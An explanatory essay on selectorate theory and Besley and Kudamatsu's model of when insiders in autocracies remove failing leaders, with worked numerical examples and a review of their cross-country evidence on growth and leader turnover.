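# Elite selectorates and the removal of failing leaders in autocracies

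## What is a selectorate, and how can it correct errors in an autocracy?

An autocracy is a state in which no regular, open contest decides who rules. Monarchies, military juntas and one-party states fit this definition, and so do many countries that hold elections, because the ruler cannot lose office through the vote. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) lists gathering information, disciplining officials, rearranging coalitions and projecting strength as autocrats' uses for elections, but does not include giving the population a chance to replace them.

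Most people live under governments of roughly this kind. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population living in the autocracies. Its definition of democracy requires free media, free association and a reasonably level playing field as well as a contest for office, so its autocracies include countries such as India that hold regular multiparty elections.

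In some autocracies a small inner group, such as a politburo, an officer corps or a royal family, can depose the ruler. Political scientists and economists call the people with a say in who rules the selectorate. Some have asked whether a selectorate can do part of the error correction that elections do elsewhere, which means noticing that a policy or a leader is failing and changing it.

An error in government can end in two ways. Suppose a state fixes the price of grain so low that farmers stop selling it. The ruler may notice the shortages and raise the price. If he doesn't, other people may replace him with someone who will. The first way depends on the ruler's own judgement, which is often the weak point. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, describe the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which people who fear reprisal censor themselves, so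 the autocrat lacks information he needs for his own survival. A ruler may also know that a policy does harm and keep it because he profits from it.

The subject here is the second route, changing the ruler, which also affects the first. A ruler who expects insiders to remove him for a famine has a reason to prevent it, so the power of removal can prevent failures even if no one uses it. An internal check, in this sense, is the selectorate's credible ability to remove a ruler who performs badly.

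### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, gives the fullest statement of the best-known theory of such groups. It describes every political system by the sizes of two groups rather than by labels such as "democracy" and "monarchy". The selectorate, S, is the set of people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

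In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In other systems it can be very small or very large. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose his successor from three candidates. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) count only the barons and the pope as the selectorate. They put the Soviet Union's selectorate close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had some slight chance of rising to political prominence. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, but he needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power. His selectorate (S) was therefore very large and his winning coalition (W) very small, the combination the theory associates with most autocracies.

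In the theory, a leader wants to stay in office and has a fixed budget. He can spend it on public goods, which benefit everyone (secure property, schools, national defence), or on private goods, which he gives to chosen supporters (monopolies, kickbacks, access to scarce currency). He keeps whatever he does not spend.

Whether a leader gains more support from public goods or private payments depends on the size of the coalition he needs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, give the example of a leader with $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to every member of society. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs more than 50, each would get less than $20 in cash, and they will prefer the public good. The size of the population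 doesn't affect this calculation. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a leader who needs only 10 supporters would still do better to hand out the $1,000.

Loyalty depends on the selectorate too. In each round of the formal model, the leader names a coalition and makes it an offer. A challenger then does the same, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The leader falls only if desertions from her coalition leave her with fewer than W supporters and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

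The challenger cannot credibly promise anything beyond the present round. Each member of the selectorate has an affinity for each candidate, and a leader prefers to keep the people who like her best, because they are the hardest to lure away. Everyone knows the members' affinities for the sitting leader, but their affinities for the challenger become known only after he takes power, when he reshuffles his coalition accordingly. Someone who helped him win therefore has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition, where W is the number of places in it and S is the size of the selectorate. With 10 places, that chance is one in two if the selectorate has 20 members and one in a thousand if it has 10,000.

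A stripped-down version of the model, with private goods only, gives an idea of how much this is worth to the leader. Let a supporter receive g in every round, and let δ be the value today of one dollar in the next round. To win him over, the challenger must offer an immediate payment of at least

g × [1 + (δ / (1 − δ)) × (1 − W/S)].

If δ is 0.9, the budget is $1,000 and the coalition has 10 members, the challenger can offer each member at most $100. With a selectorate of 20, the challenger has to offer a supporter 5.5 times what the leader now pays, so the leader can keep the coalition's support for about $18 per member. With a selectorate of 10,000, the multiple is almost 10, so the leader can pay each member about $10 and keep about $900 of the budget. Members of the same-sized coalition accept less in the larger selectorate because they are easier to replace.

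This is the "loyalty norm", and it hinders error correction. Insiders who could bring the ruler down by deserting him have the most to lose from doing so when W is small relative to S. In later work by two of the four theorists, the problem worsens the longer a ruler stays in office. In a talk published by Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita described a version in which leaders learn only gradually whom they can trust. Supporters who survive the early reshuffles grow more confident of their places, so the ruler can pay them less, and he faces fewer coups and revolutions as his tenure lengthens.

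To test whether bad policy goes unpunished in such systems, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared how long leaders last. They classed leaders as exceptionally good performers if their countries stayed out of military conflict and had income growth in the top quarter of all countries. They classed leaders as exceptionally bad performers if their countries had black-market exchange premiums in the top quarter, a sign that the government was rationing currency to its friends.

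| Size of coalition | Policy | Even chance of lasting | One-in-ten chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Good | 4.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Large | Bad | 1.5 years | 8 years |
| Small | Good | 5 years | 13.5 years |
| Small | Bad | 4 years | 19 years |

Under a large coalition, bad policy hurts a ruler's chances of staying in office throughout his tenure, while under a small one it hurts them a little early on and later seems to help. The comparison is rough, since a black-market premium is not the opposite of growth and peace, and the four describe their own measures of S and W as "crude and primitive". Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, raised a more damaging objection to the statistics in the 2003 book, arguing that the method left out relevant variables and that the effects credited to coalition size belonged to democracy in general.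 The four conceded that they had mis-specified the original tests and published new ones, which they say support the theory. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remain sceptical because nobody has yet measured W well enough to separate it from political competition and political rights.

Gallagher and Hanson also object to the theory itself, because it gives every member of the selectorate the same preferences, so only the number of insiders can matter, not who they are. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and later China and Vietnam, grew fast under narrow elites, which is hard to explain if a small coalition always wants private favours. An elite may want development for its own sake, or may want things for itself that also lead to development. Bueno de Mesquita's later results are compatible with this. In the 2022 talk he reported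 that coalition size has no significant effect on the rate of growth, though growth varies far more under small coalitions than under large ones. Some small coalitions evidently preside over very good results and others over disasters, and the sizes of the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) are not enough to distinguish them.

### The narrower selectorate

In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) borrowed the word "selectorate" for a theory of that difference and narrowed it to mean the insiders who can depose the leader. Under the broader definition, a one-party state's selectorate may include millions of people who could in principle rise to influence, rather than just the handful who could actually remove the ruler. Besley and Kudamatsu identify the selectorate in China after Mao as the Communist Party's Politburo, a body of around 20 people, and in Brazil under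 military rule in the late 1960s as the armed forces.

From here on, "selectorate" has the narrow meaning, which better suits the question of removal. This meaning also partly avoids an objection in Gallagher and Hanson's companion article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, that the original concepts are hard to apply where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or have no force. One can ask who was able to remove a ruler even when no constitution provides for it. But the answer may be clear only after someone has tried, which makes the group hard to identify in advance.

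### What removal requires

Insiders with the power to remove a ruler will correct an error only if they see the failure, can act together, and expect to be better off afterwards.

Insiders can find it hard to see that a ruler is failing, because they often depend on the same reports as the ruler. Egorov and Sonin observe that ministries, advisory bodies and intelligence services, which gather and sift information in democracies, fail at this in authoritarian regimes, and that rulers often design them to fail. Insiders must also judge whether the ruler is to blame. A collapse in the oil price and a botched industrial plan can produce the same growth figure, but only the botched plan is a reason to change the leader.

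A general who thinks the ruler should go needs allies, but the first colleague he sounds out may report him. Besley and Kudamatsu cite earlier research in which autocrats bribe loyalists and punish plotters so that no group large enough to oust them can form, which would help to explain how Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire so badly for so long. Their own model leaves out this obstacle, so its conclusions apply to insiders who can already coordinate. A ruler will not normally give his colleagues that ability out of goodwill. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a strategic dictator shares power only under specific conditions, one of which is that his challengers can credibly punish him.

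Removing a leader exposes insiders to two dangers. The new ruler may not need a particular insider, which is the danger the loyalty norm describes. A struggle over the leadership may also let the insiders' opponents take the state, which threatens the insiders as a group. Besley and Kudamatsu build their theory around this second danger.

"Better off" here means better off as the insiders themselves judge it, and the two theories differ most over what insiders value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a ruler with a small coalition who spends on the public at his supporters' expense is likely to lose them to a rival. Such insiders would use their power against a good policy as readily as against a bad one, and a change of leader would raise their own income but correct nothing else. In Besley and Kudamatsu's theory, insiders benefit from good government along with everyone else,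 so they have a motive to punish a ruler who fails to provide it. Real elites presumably want both private income and good government. The case for an internal check depends on their caring enough about the shared benefits for this to affect how they use their power.

### Personalist and institutionalised autocracies

Autocracies differ widely in how far they meet these conditions, and researchers commonly sort them by how tightly one person holds power. In a personalist autocracy, one person or a tiny circle rules without effective limits from a party, army or legislature. Blattman and colleagues give Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as examples. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, army, family or legislature limits the ruler. Blattman and colleagues' examples are Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and Singapore under the People's Action Party.

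The distinction is separate from how harsh a regime is, since a ruling party can repress the population thoroughly and still restrain its own leader. The party gives insiders a body that outlasts any one leader and can put forward the next. Egorov and Sonin credit institutionalised parties with solving the problem of succession, which they call nearly unsolvable in a personalist dictatorship. They name the PRI from 1930 to 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019 as parties that regularly rotated their top leaders.

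Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that the two types differ by degree, although they divide them sharply for their statistics. They also note that regimes can change type, and describe Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as having systematically removed institutional checks in recent years, Putin in a state that had fewer of them to begin with.

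## When is it in the insiders' interest to remove a failing leader?

Besley and Kudamatsu present a small mathematical model of the insiders' choice between keeping a failing leader and risking the loss of the state to their opponents. They derive a condition under which insiders will take the risk, and that condition implies how a ruler who anticipates their decision will behave.

### The model

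Two groups, A and B, live through two periods. Group A holds power at the start, and in each period the leader makes two decisions.

One decision is about a policy that affects everyone alike. The right choice depends on circumstances that only the leader can see. Every citizen gains Δ if he chooses well and nothing if he chooses badly. For example, a government might build a port either where ships need one or on land that belongs to the leader's friends.

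The leader's other decision is how to divide the state's revenue between the groups. A leader always gives his own group as much as laws and institutions allow, so each member of group A would lose a fixed amount, τ, if group B took over. This loss is larger when there is more revenue to divide, or when the leader can divide it more unequally.

A share π of the potential leaders in each group are good, meaning they always choose the policy that benefits everyone. The rest are bad and can collect a private rent, such as a bribe, by choosing the wrong policy. The rent is random, with mean μ, and G(x) is the probability that it is below x. It is always larger than Δ, so a bad leader who ignored the future would always take it. Nobody else can observe a leader's type directly.

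At the end of the first period, the selectorate, which consists of the politically active members of group A, sees how the policy turned out. If they keep the leader, no contest takes place. If they dismiss him, he becomes an ordinary member of group A, and an untried candidate from each group competes for power. The probability that group A's candidate wins, so that the ruling group keeps power after removing its own leader, is called the continuity probability, p. It is high if most politically active people belong to group A, or if group A can keep group B's supporters away from the contest.

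The model describes an autocracy because a contest for power happens only if the selectorate dismisses its leader, whereas in a democracy the contest would happen anyway.

### The decision to remove

The second period is the last, so a leader in office then does not risk being removed for what he does. A good leader chooses well, and a bad one takes his rent. An untried leader from either group is therefore worth πΔ, on average, to every citizen.

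Suppose the first period's policy was bad. The insiders now know that their leader is bad, since a good one would never have chosen it. If they keep him, they get nothing from policy in the second period, but their group is sure to keep its larger share of the revenue. If they dismiss him, they can expect πΔ from his successor's policy, but they run a risk of 1 − p of losing τ. They dismiss him if

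(1 − p)τ < πΔ.

If the policy was good, the insiders keep the leader. He is at least as likely to be good as an untried replacement, and dismissing him would risk their revenue without any benefit.

Insiders may tolerate a failing leader because they fear the other group (a low p or a high τ) or because they expect little from any successor (a low π or a low Δ). A leader can therefore benefit from insiders' cynicism as well as their fear, since insiders who think all politicians are corrupt have no reason to risk a new one.

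The bad leader makes his own calculation beforehand. If he chooses the good policy, he gains Δ now, like any other citizen, and stays in office, where he can expect a rent of μ in the second period. If he takes the rent now, he spends the second period as an ordinary member of group A. He then gains πΔ on average from his successor's policy and faces an expected loss of (1 − p)τ in revenue. Keeping office is therefore worth μ − πΔ + (1 − p)τ to him, and he will turn down any rent smaller than this amount plus Δ. The chance that a bad leader behaves well is

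G(μ − πΔ + (1 − p)τ + Δ).

This formula applies only if insiders would dismiss him for failing. If the removal condition does not hold, he keeps office whatever he does, so he always takes the rent and the chance is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of potential leaders are good (π = 0.3), and good policy and control of the state are each worth 10 to an insider (Δ = 10, τ = 10). Rents are equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30, so their average is 20. A replacement's policy is worth 3 on average (0.3 × 10), so insiders will remove a failing leader if doing so costs them less than 3 in expected revenue.

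| Continuity probability (p) | Expected loss from removal | Would insiders remove a failing leader? | Rents a bad leader turns down | Chance that he behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Up to 27 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Yes | Up to 28 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | Yes | Up to 29.5 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 4 | No | None | 0 |

A bad leader's behavior changes abruptly at p = 0.7, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. Just above that point he almost always behaves, and at or below it he never does. His wish to stay in office is about the same on both sides, but below 0.7 he knows the insiders would rather keep a leader they know to be bad than risk a contest.

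A group that is certain to keep power disciplines its leader slightly less than one with a small risk of losing it, because a dismissed leader still belongs to group A. He loses only his future rents if the group is secure, but otherwise his dismissal also endangers his share of the revenue, which gives him another reason to avoid it. Greater insecurity therefore makes the leader more careful, up to the point where the insiders become unwilling to remove him.

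Most of the benefit in the example comes from the threat of removal, which prevents bad policy much more effectively than removal itself selects better leaders. At p = 0.9, the chance of good policy in the first period is 93%, because the 30% of leaders who are good choose it and so do nine-tenths of the rest. The insiders remove a leader only 7% of the time, and his successor has only a 30% chance of being good. In the second period, when the threat is gone, the chance of good policy falls to about 32%, barely above the 30% from choosing a leader at random.

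The amount of revenue at stake can matter as much as the group's grip on power. If p = 0.75 and an oil discovery raises τ from 10 to 20, the expected loss from removal rises from 2.5 to 5, and the chance that a bad leader behaves well drops from 0.975 to zero, even though the country's institutions have not changed. Rules that limit how unequally a ruler can divide revenue have the opposite effect and can make removal safe enough for insiders to attempt. Beyond that point, stricter limits weaken discipline slightly, because the leader has less to lose if the other group takes over. If p is 1, such limits have no effect on policy.

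At the other extreme, Besley and Kudamatsu treat a p of zero as personal rule, in which the group's power depends entirely on one man. Insiders would then remove him only if a replacement's policy were worth more to them than control of the state. In the example, the policy is worth 3 and control is worth 10, so they would keep him.

Besley and Kudamatsu also consider what happens if group B may challenge for power even when the insiders keep their leader. This weakens the leader's incentive to behave well, because doing so no longer guarantees that he stays. Political stability therefore helps, provided the insiders can discipline him. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a secure dictator promotes growth because he expects to tax the proceeds. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, the leader does not gain from growth in this way, and stability is useful only because it lets the insiders hold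 him to account.

### Repression, bribes and safe exits

So far the insiders can always remove their leader if they want to. Now suppose he can stop them by paying b, the cost of repression. He could take his rent, pay b and stay in office. This is better for him than leaving if b is less than the value of keeping office, μ − πΔ + (1 − p)τ, which is 18 in the example at p = 0.9. The chance that he behaves well becomes

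G(Δ + the smaller of b and μ − πΔ + (1 − p)τ).

If b is 18 or more, the chance stays at 0.9. If b is 5, the leader turns down only rents below 15, and the chance falls to 0.25. If repression is free, it falls to zero. Whenever b is below 18, the insiders never succeed in removing anyone, and only the cost of repression restrains the leader. Anything that lowers that cost, such as a loyal secret police or automated surveillance, therefore weakens that restraint even if the ruling group is as secure as before.

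A leader can also pay the insiders to overlook his failure. Each of them would gain πΔ − (1 − p)τ by removing him, which is 2 at p = 0.9, so a bribe of about that size is enough. With three insiders the total is 6. Bribing them has the same effect as a repression cost of 6, and the chance that he behaves well is 0.3. With nine insiders the total is 18, bribery is no better for him than dismissal, and the chance returns to 0.9. The larger selectorate is too expensive to bribe, even if its members are no more public-spirited than those of the smaller one.

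Slightly insecure insiders are also easier to bribe than secure ones. With nine insiders and p = 0.75, each would gain only 0.5 from removal, so the leader can bribe all nine for 4.5, and the chance that he behaves well falls from 0.975 to about 0.23. When the insiders are secure (p = 1), each would want 3. The total of 27 is more than his office is worth to him, so the chance stays at 0.85. The small advantage of a slightly insecure group therefore depends on its insiders refusing bribes.

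A selectorate may also be too large. In *Accountability in One-party Government*, Li and Gilli (2011) model insiders who risk exclusion from the next leader's coalition if they abandon the current leader. In this model, good policy requires a medium-sized selectorate. If the selectorate is very small, its members are completely loyal and the leader can steal freely. If it is very large, office is worth less to the leader, who may prefer to take a large rent and leave office.

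The value of holding office also depends on what happens to leaders who lose it. The prospect of prison or death gives a bad leader a stronger reason to behave, but also a stronger reason to repress or bribe the people who might remove him. Besley and Kudamatsu conclude that offering bad leaders an attractive exit could sometimes improve policy.

In the example, let p be 0.9 and let repression cost 15. Leaving office costs a bad leader 18, so he would rather repress. He turns down rents up to 25, which makes his chance of behaving well 0.75, and if he misbehaves he stays in office. Suppose instead that a dismissed leader receives a pension worth 4. Leaving then costs him 14, less than repression, so he no longer represses. His chance of behaving well falls to 0.70, but the insiders can now replace him if he misbehaves. Good policy becomes a little less likely in the first period (0.79 instead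 of 0.825) and more likely in the second (0.36 instead of 0.30). The pension weakens the threat of dismissal but lets the insiders carry it out, so whether it helps depends on the parameter values. A pension generous enough to make dismissal attractive would remove the threat.

### How democracies compare

Besley and Kudamatsu apply the same assumptions to a democracy, in which every citizen votes and a contest always takes place at the end of the first period. Whether elections discipline the leader depends on group B's voters. A group A leader they know to be good offers them Δ, while an untried candidate from their own group offers πΔ in policy and an extra τ in revenue. If (1 − π)Δ is less than τ, they vote for their own candidate even when the leader is good.

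The example falls into this category because 7 is less than 10. Good policy wins the leader no votes from the other side, so his reward for it is uncertain. If group A wins such elections half the time, a bad leader turns down rents up to 18.5 and behaves well with a probability of about 0.43. This is much worse than an autocracy with p = 0.9 and much better than one with p = 0.6.

If control of the revenue matters less, group B's voters may reward a leader from group A for good policy. He then keeps office if he performs and risks losing everything if he doesn't. The formula for his behaviour is the same as in the successful autocracy, except that group A's chance of winning an election replaces p. That chance is normally lower than p, so he has more to fear from failure and behaves slightly better.

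For a given τ, this ranks four kinds of regime. A responsive democracy, where voters reward good policy, is best. A successful autocracy, where the selectorate is able and willing to remove the leader, comes second. A polarised democracy, where people vote for their group regardless of the leader's record, is third, and a bad autocracy, where the leader stays in office however he performs, is last. At p = 0.9 in the example, the autocracy does better than the polarised democracy if τ is between 7 and 30. Above 30, the autocracy's insiders are too afraid to remove the leader, and the polarised democracy does better.

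The top place in this ranking is less secure than it looks, because Besley and Kudamatsu use the best outcome that a democracy can sustain. Voters understand that bad leaders imitate good ones, so they learn little about a leader's type from one good term. With the example's other numbers unchanged, they would reward him reliably only if τ were about 0.3. At that value, the responsive democracy and the autocracy with p = 0.9 score almost the same, at 0.858 and 0.852.

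The model can also produce autocracies that outperform every democracy. If autocrats face fewer limits on how they divide revenue, τ is larger, and a leader whose group is fairly secure has more to lose by failing. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that this helps explain why the fastest-growing regimes include so many autocracies. In such autocracies, however, the leader serves the general interest partly because his group takes so much from everyone else.

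### Fear as an instrument of rule

The idea that followers keep a bad ruler for fear of a worse one comes from Padro i Miquel (2006), in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies*. He used it to explain why some African rulers kept the support of ethnic groups they were robbing. In his model, followers can oust their ruler without direct losses. They face no repression and have no difficulty acting together, so only fear of what comes next protects the ruler.

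In each period the ruler taxes both groups and hands out patronage, such as government jobs, to his own. His followers put up with him as long as what he takes from them, minus the value of the patronage, is no more than

δ × (the fall in their chance of keeping power if they oust him) × (the value of living under their own ruler minus the value of living under the other group's).

A self-interested ruler takes exactly this much, where δ again discounts benefits in the next period. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, the leader either fails or does not, so discipline collapses all at once. Padro i Miquel's ruler can adjust how much he steals, so his theft rises smoothly with his followers' fear.

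One group's fear also increases theft by the other group's rulers. The state taxes economic activities rather than people, and people can switch activities if theirs are taxed too heavily, so a ruler can't tax the other group much more than his own. But if his followers tolerate a higher tax, he can raise it for everyone. The other group then fears him more, and will tolerate more theft from a ruler of its own when it holds power. The problem is worse where people can't easily switch, as with farmers whose wealth is in coffee or cocoa trees.

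Besley and Kudamatsu take p and τ as given. Padro i Miquel shows that a ruler has reasons to influence both, since he benefits if his group is strong while he leads it and weak without him. A road remains after he falls, so it gives his followers no reason to defend him, whereas a patronage job may disappear with him. He can also make his followers more afraid of the other group's revenge. Padro i Miquel cites Liberia under Samuel Doe, where ordinary members of Doe's Krahn group received few benefits from the government but helped defend it because they expected retribution for its atrocities against other groups.

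His evidence is historical cases like this one, which fit the theory but don't measure how much fear contributed. They do show that a group can lose its position when it loses its ruler. When Jomo Kenyatta died in 1978, power in Kenya moved from his group, the Kikuyu, to the Kalenjin, the group of his successor, Daniel arap Moi.

The two models differ on whether giving the excluded group a say would help. In Padro i Miquel's model, both groups could escape the trap if each agreed to oust any ruler who stole from anyone, though this takes trust that divided societies tend to lack. Besley and Kudamatsu find that a say in choosing the leader may not improve policy if the groups care mainly about revenue. The models differ because Besley and Kudamatsu assume that a contest for power changes who receives the larger share of revenue but not how unequal the shares are. If regular participation also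 made the shares more equal, insiders would have less to fear from removing their leader.

### Do insiders want what the public wants?

Insiders in this model share the benefit of good policy, Δ, with everyone else, but real insiders may also profit from policies that harm the public. The bribery calculation also applies to these profits. If each insider in the example receives favours worth 2 or more that depend on the present ruler, none of them will want to remove him, even if he never offers an explicit bribe.

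The excluded group can also be heavily exploited even when policy is good for everyone. In the example, members of group B benefit as much as anyone from the 93% chance of good policy in the first period. But they receive 10 less in revenue than they would under a ruler of their own, a loss equal to what good policy is worth to them. Besley and Kudamatsu acknowledge that their "successful" autocracy may be bad for society as a whole, since their measure of success leaves out how the state divides its revenue. Discussing China after Mao in their 2011 paper, Li and Gilli similarly argue that accountability to insiders alone leads to high inequality, because the insiders receive all the redistribution. They also argue that the Communist Party kept pursuing growth after 1989 partly because it feared a revolt by everyone else.

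The model also treats the insiders as a single actor. All members of group A have the same preferences, so no faction joins the opposition to bring the regime down. Real selectorates contain rivals, who may want to remove a leader for reasons unrelated to his performance.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, give an example with three factions of strengths 3, 4 and 5. No faction has a majority. Two could join to eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so all three survive. The leader comes from the strongest faction, which gains one unit of strength in each period that it holds the leadership. The other two together can match it at strength 7, but at 8 it could eliminate them both, so they replace the leader just before it reaches 8, whether he has governed well or badly. Such regular replacement can still help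 if rulers get worse with time.

Insiders may also remove a leader to protect themselves from a revolution. *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies* (Dorsch and Maarek, 2015) models rulers who extract money on behalf of the elite, which makes a revolt more likely. Citizens judge the ruler by results, and the elite can prevent a revolution by replacing him because citizens know less about his successor. The leader is removed in response to failure, but the elite that benefited from the extraction stays in power.

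### What insiders know about the ruler

In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, insiders learn about their leader only from the results of his policy. Gilli and Li (2021), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, argue that insiders who know their leader well can lose their check on him.

The worked example shows why a bad leader has a reason to choose the good policy only if the insiders might mistake him for a good leader. Suppose they know from the start that he is bad, and p is 0.9. Replacing him gains them 3 in policy and loses them 1 in expected revenue, so they will do it even if he has just chosen the good policy. He knows this, so he takes the rent. At p = 0.6 they keep him whatever he does, so he takes the rent then too.

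Knowledge helps the insiders choose which leaders to remove. At p = 0.9 they would now remove every bad leader after the first period, which raises the chance of good policy in the second from about 0.32 to 0.51. But the chance of good policy in the first period falls from 0.93 to 0.30, so the total over the two periods is much lower. The result might be less bad over many periods, because well-informed insiders could keep replacing leaders until they found a good one, although each attempt would put their power at risk again.

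Gilli and Li develop the argument in a model in which citizens can also revolt. Insiders are strong if the selectorate is large, because each member then has a better chance of a place under the next ruler. Strong insiders who know that the ruler is bad remove him regardless of his policy. The result is a predatory autocracy with coups, in which leaders change often and policy stays bad. Weak insiders would rather keep a bad ruler than risk their places, and only the prospect of a revolution can make them act. If citizens will revolt after bad policy but not after good, the insiders will remove the ruler only after bad policy, so he again has a reason to choose good policy. For this to work, revolt must be neither so easy that citizens try it whatever the policy nor so hard that they never do. Li and Gilli likewise found, using an earlier model in *Coups, revolutions and efficient policies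 in autocracies* (2015), that policy suffers when a dictator is either very strong or very weak.

Gilli and Li say their theory may partly explain why dictators often get worse with time, since insiders learn more about a ruler the longer he serves. One of their examples is Robert Mugabe, whose early years in power brought better health care and education to Zimbabwe. Life expectancy reached 59 years in 1990 but had fallen to 37 by 2005. However, strong insiders who knew he was a bad ruler should have removed him quickly. Zimbabwe's economy was collapsing by 1999, and he stayed in office until a coup in 2017. The insiders' weakness or fear explains those 18 years better than their knowledge of him does.

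## What did Besley and Kudamatsu find in the record of autocracies?

To test their model against history, Besley and Kudamatsu used performance figures to identify successful autocracies, so that they could not pick countries to suit the theory. They then asked whether these autocracies changed rulers more often than others, and whether their ruling groups could survive the loss of a leader.

### Which autocracies succeeded?

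Besley and Kudamatsu used Polity IV, a data set that scores each country's political institutions every year from −10 to 10, with higher scores for more democratic ones. They counted a year as autocratic if the score was zero or below. They treated a run of autocratic years as one regime, however many rulers it had, as long as Polity recorded no change in how the chief executive came to office, what limits he faced or how people could take part in politics. By this rule, China from 1976 to 2004 counts as one regime, and Brazil's military government of 1964 to 1985 counts as four. They left out regimes that lasted less than five full calendar years, since a short one might do well through luck or by inheriting a healthy economy.

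Besley and Kudamatsu counted an autocracy as an economic success if its income per head grew faster than in 80% of all 313 regimes, democracies included, which meant at least 3.7% a year. Thirty-five autocracies met this standard, about one in five of the 177 in their main test of turnover, which is the same rate as for regimes in general. Growth rates varied more among autocracies than among democracies, with more very good and very bad results.

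A country may grow fast for reasons unrelated to its regime, so Besley and Kudamatsu ran three further checks. They compared each regime's growth with the country's average and with the average for regimes that started at a similar level of income. They also marked down regimes of less than ten years that followed a slump, since their growth might only have been a recovery. Twenty-one of the 35 regimes passed every check that applied to them. Singapore failed the first because its regime had lasted since independence, so the regime's growth could hardly exceed the country's average.

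The checks did not remove every doubtful case. Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer, grew fastest, at 28% a year, and passes all three. Liberia under the warlord Charles Taylor, which was emerging from civil war, also passes all three. North Korea is among the 35, though it fails the first check. Fast income growth is evidently a poor guide to whether a government serves its people.

Besley and Kudamatsu ran parallel tests for health and schooling. They estimated the life expectancy and primary school enrolment that each country's income would predict, and measured how far each regime exceeded the prediction. They counted the top fifth of regimes as successes. An autocracy earned a point for each of the three lists it appeared on and another for passing that list's checks. The twelve regimes that scored at least four out of six make up the core list of successes.

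| Regime | Growth per year | Extra life expectancy | Extra enrolment | Besley and Kudamatsu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1948–77 | 7.6% | 17.5 years | 34 points | Fits |
| Spain, 1939–75 | 5.8% | 6.8 years | 30 points | Does not fit |
| South Korea, 1973–81 | 5.5% | 7.8 years | 25 points | Does not fit |
| Brazil, 1965–74 | 5.9% | – | 42 points | Fits |
| Chile, 1973–81 | – | 7.7 years | 23 points | No case study |
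| China, 1976–2004 | 7.9% | 12.4 years | 31 points | Fits |
| Cuba, 1961–76 | – | 17.5 years | 48 points | No case study |
| Greece, 1967–74 | 7.9% | 7.9 years | – | No case study |
| Panama, 1969–78 | – | 11.0 years | 30 points | No case study |
| Poland, 1947–80 | 5.8% | 12.7 years | – | No case study |
| Portugal, 1930–74 | 5.8% | 6.2 years | – | Fits |
| Thailand, 1958–68 | 5.3% | 10.7 years | – | Fits |

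A dash means that the regime was not in the top fifth or that there were no data. The figures often cover only part of a regime's time in power. Spain's growth figures, for instance, begin in 1950, eleven years after Franco won the civil war.

The growth list also depends on where one regime ends and the next begins. When Besley and Kudamatsu treated each ruler as a separate regime, Brazil and Thailand dropped out because no ruler in those years lasted long enough to count. When they used a different data set on political institutions, Brazil and Greece dropped out because the new data set split their good years between regimes. Chile and Poland also dropped out, because it put their good years in the same regime as the poor 1980s.

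Besley and Kudamatsu found little in a country's background that predicted economic success. Neither ethnic divisions nor the death rate of early European settlers, which some economists use to explain the quality of institutions today, predicted it. High oil prices seemed to make success less likely. Among oil exporters, when the price was about $12 a barrel higher, the chance of success was 25 percentage points lower. That would fit the model, in which larger revenue makes insiders more afraid to remove a leader. But the association disappeared when they used growth rates instead of the pass mark, or when they counted even the smallest net exporters as oil exporters.

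### Did they change rulers more often?

If insiders can remove a bad leader only in successful autocracies, those autocracies should change leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Besley and Kudamatsu counted changes using Archigos, a data set of national leaders. The chance of a new leader in any year was 13% in the economically successful autocracies, 7% in the unsuccessful ones and 26% in democracies.

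They also express these rates as average times in office: seven and a half years in successful autocracies, nine in unsuccessful ones and just over four in democracies. The nine-year figure is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a 7% yearly chance of change implies about 14 years in office. An average of nine years would imply a yearly chance of about 11%, and so a much smaller gap between the two groups of autocracies.

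The association held when Besley and Kudamatsu allowed for region and the decade in which each regime began. Regimes with one standard deviation more turnover, or about one extra change of leader every nine years, were about 11 percentage points more likely to succeed economically. The result also held for the 21 regimes that passed all the checks, and after excluding leaders who died or retired through illness.

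They found no such link for health or schooling. They suggest that insiders can pay for private doctors and schools, and so care less about how well the ruler provides public ones. If so, the selectorate corrects only the errors that affect its members. They also found no link for the core list, though that test had only 38 regimes and could easily have missed one.

Besley and Kudamatsu claim only a correlation between turnover and performance. In their model, both depend on how secure the insiders are, so neither simply causes the other. The best-run autocracy in the model need not have the most turnover. In the previous section's example, good policy was most likely at a continuity probability of 0.75, where the threat of removal worked so well that insiders removed leaders less than 2% of the time. At a probability of 1, they removed leaders about 10% of the time and policy was slightly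 worse.

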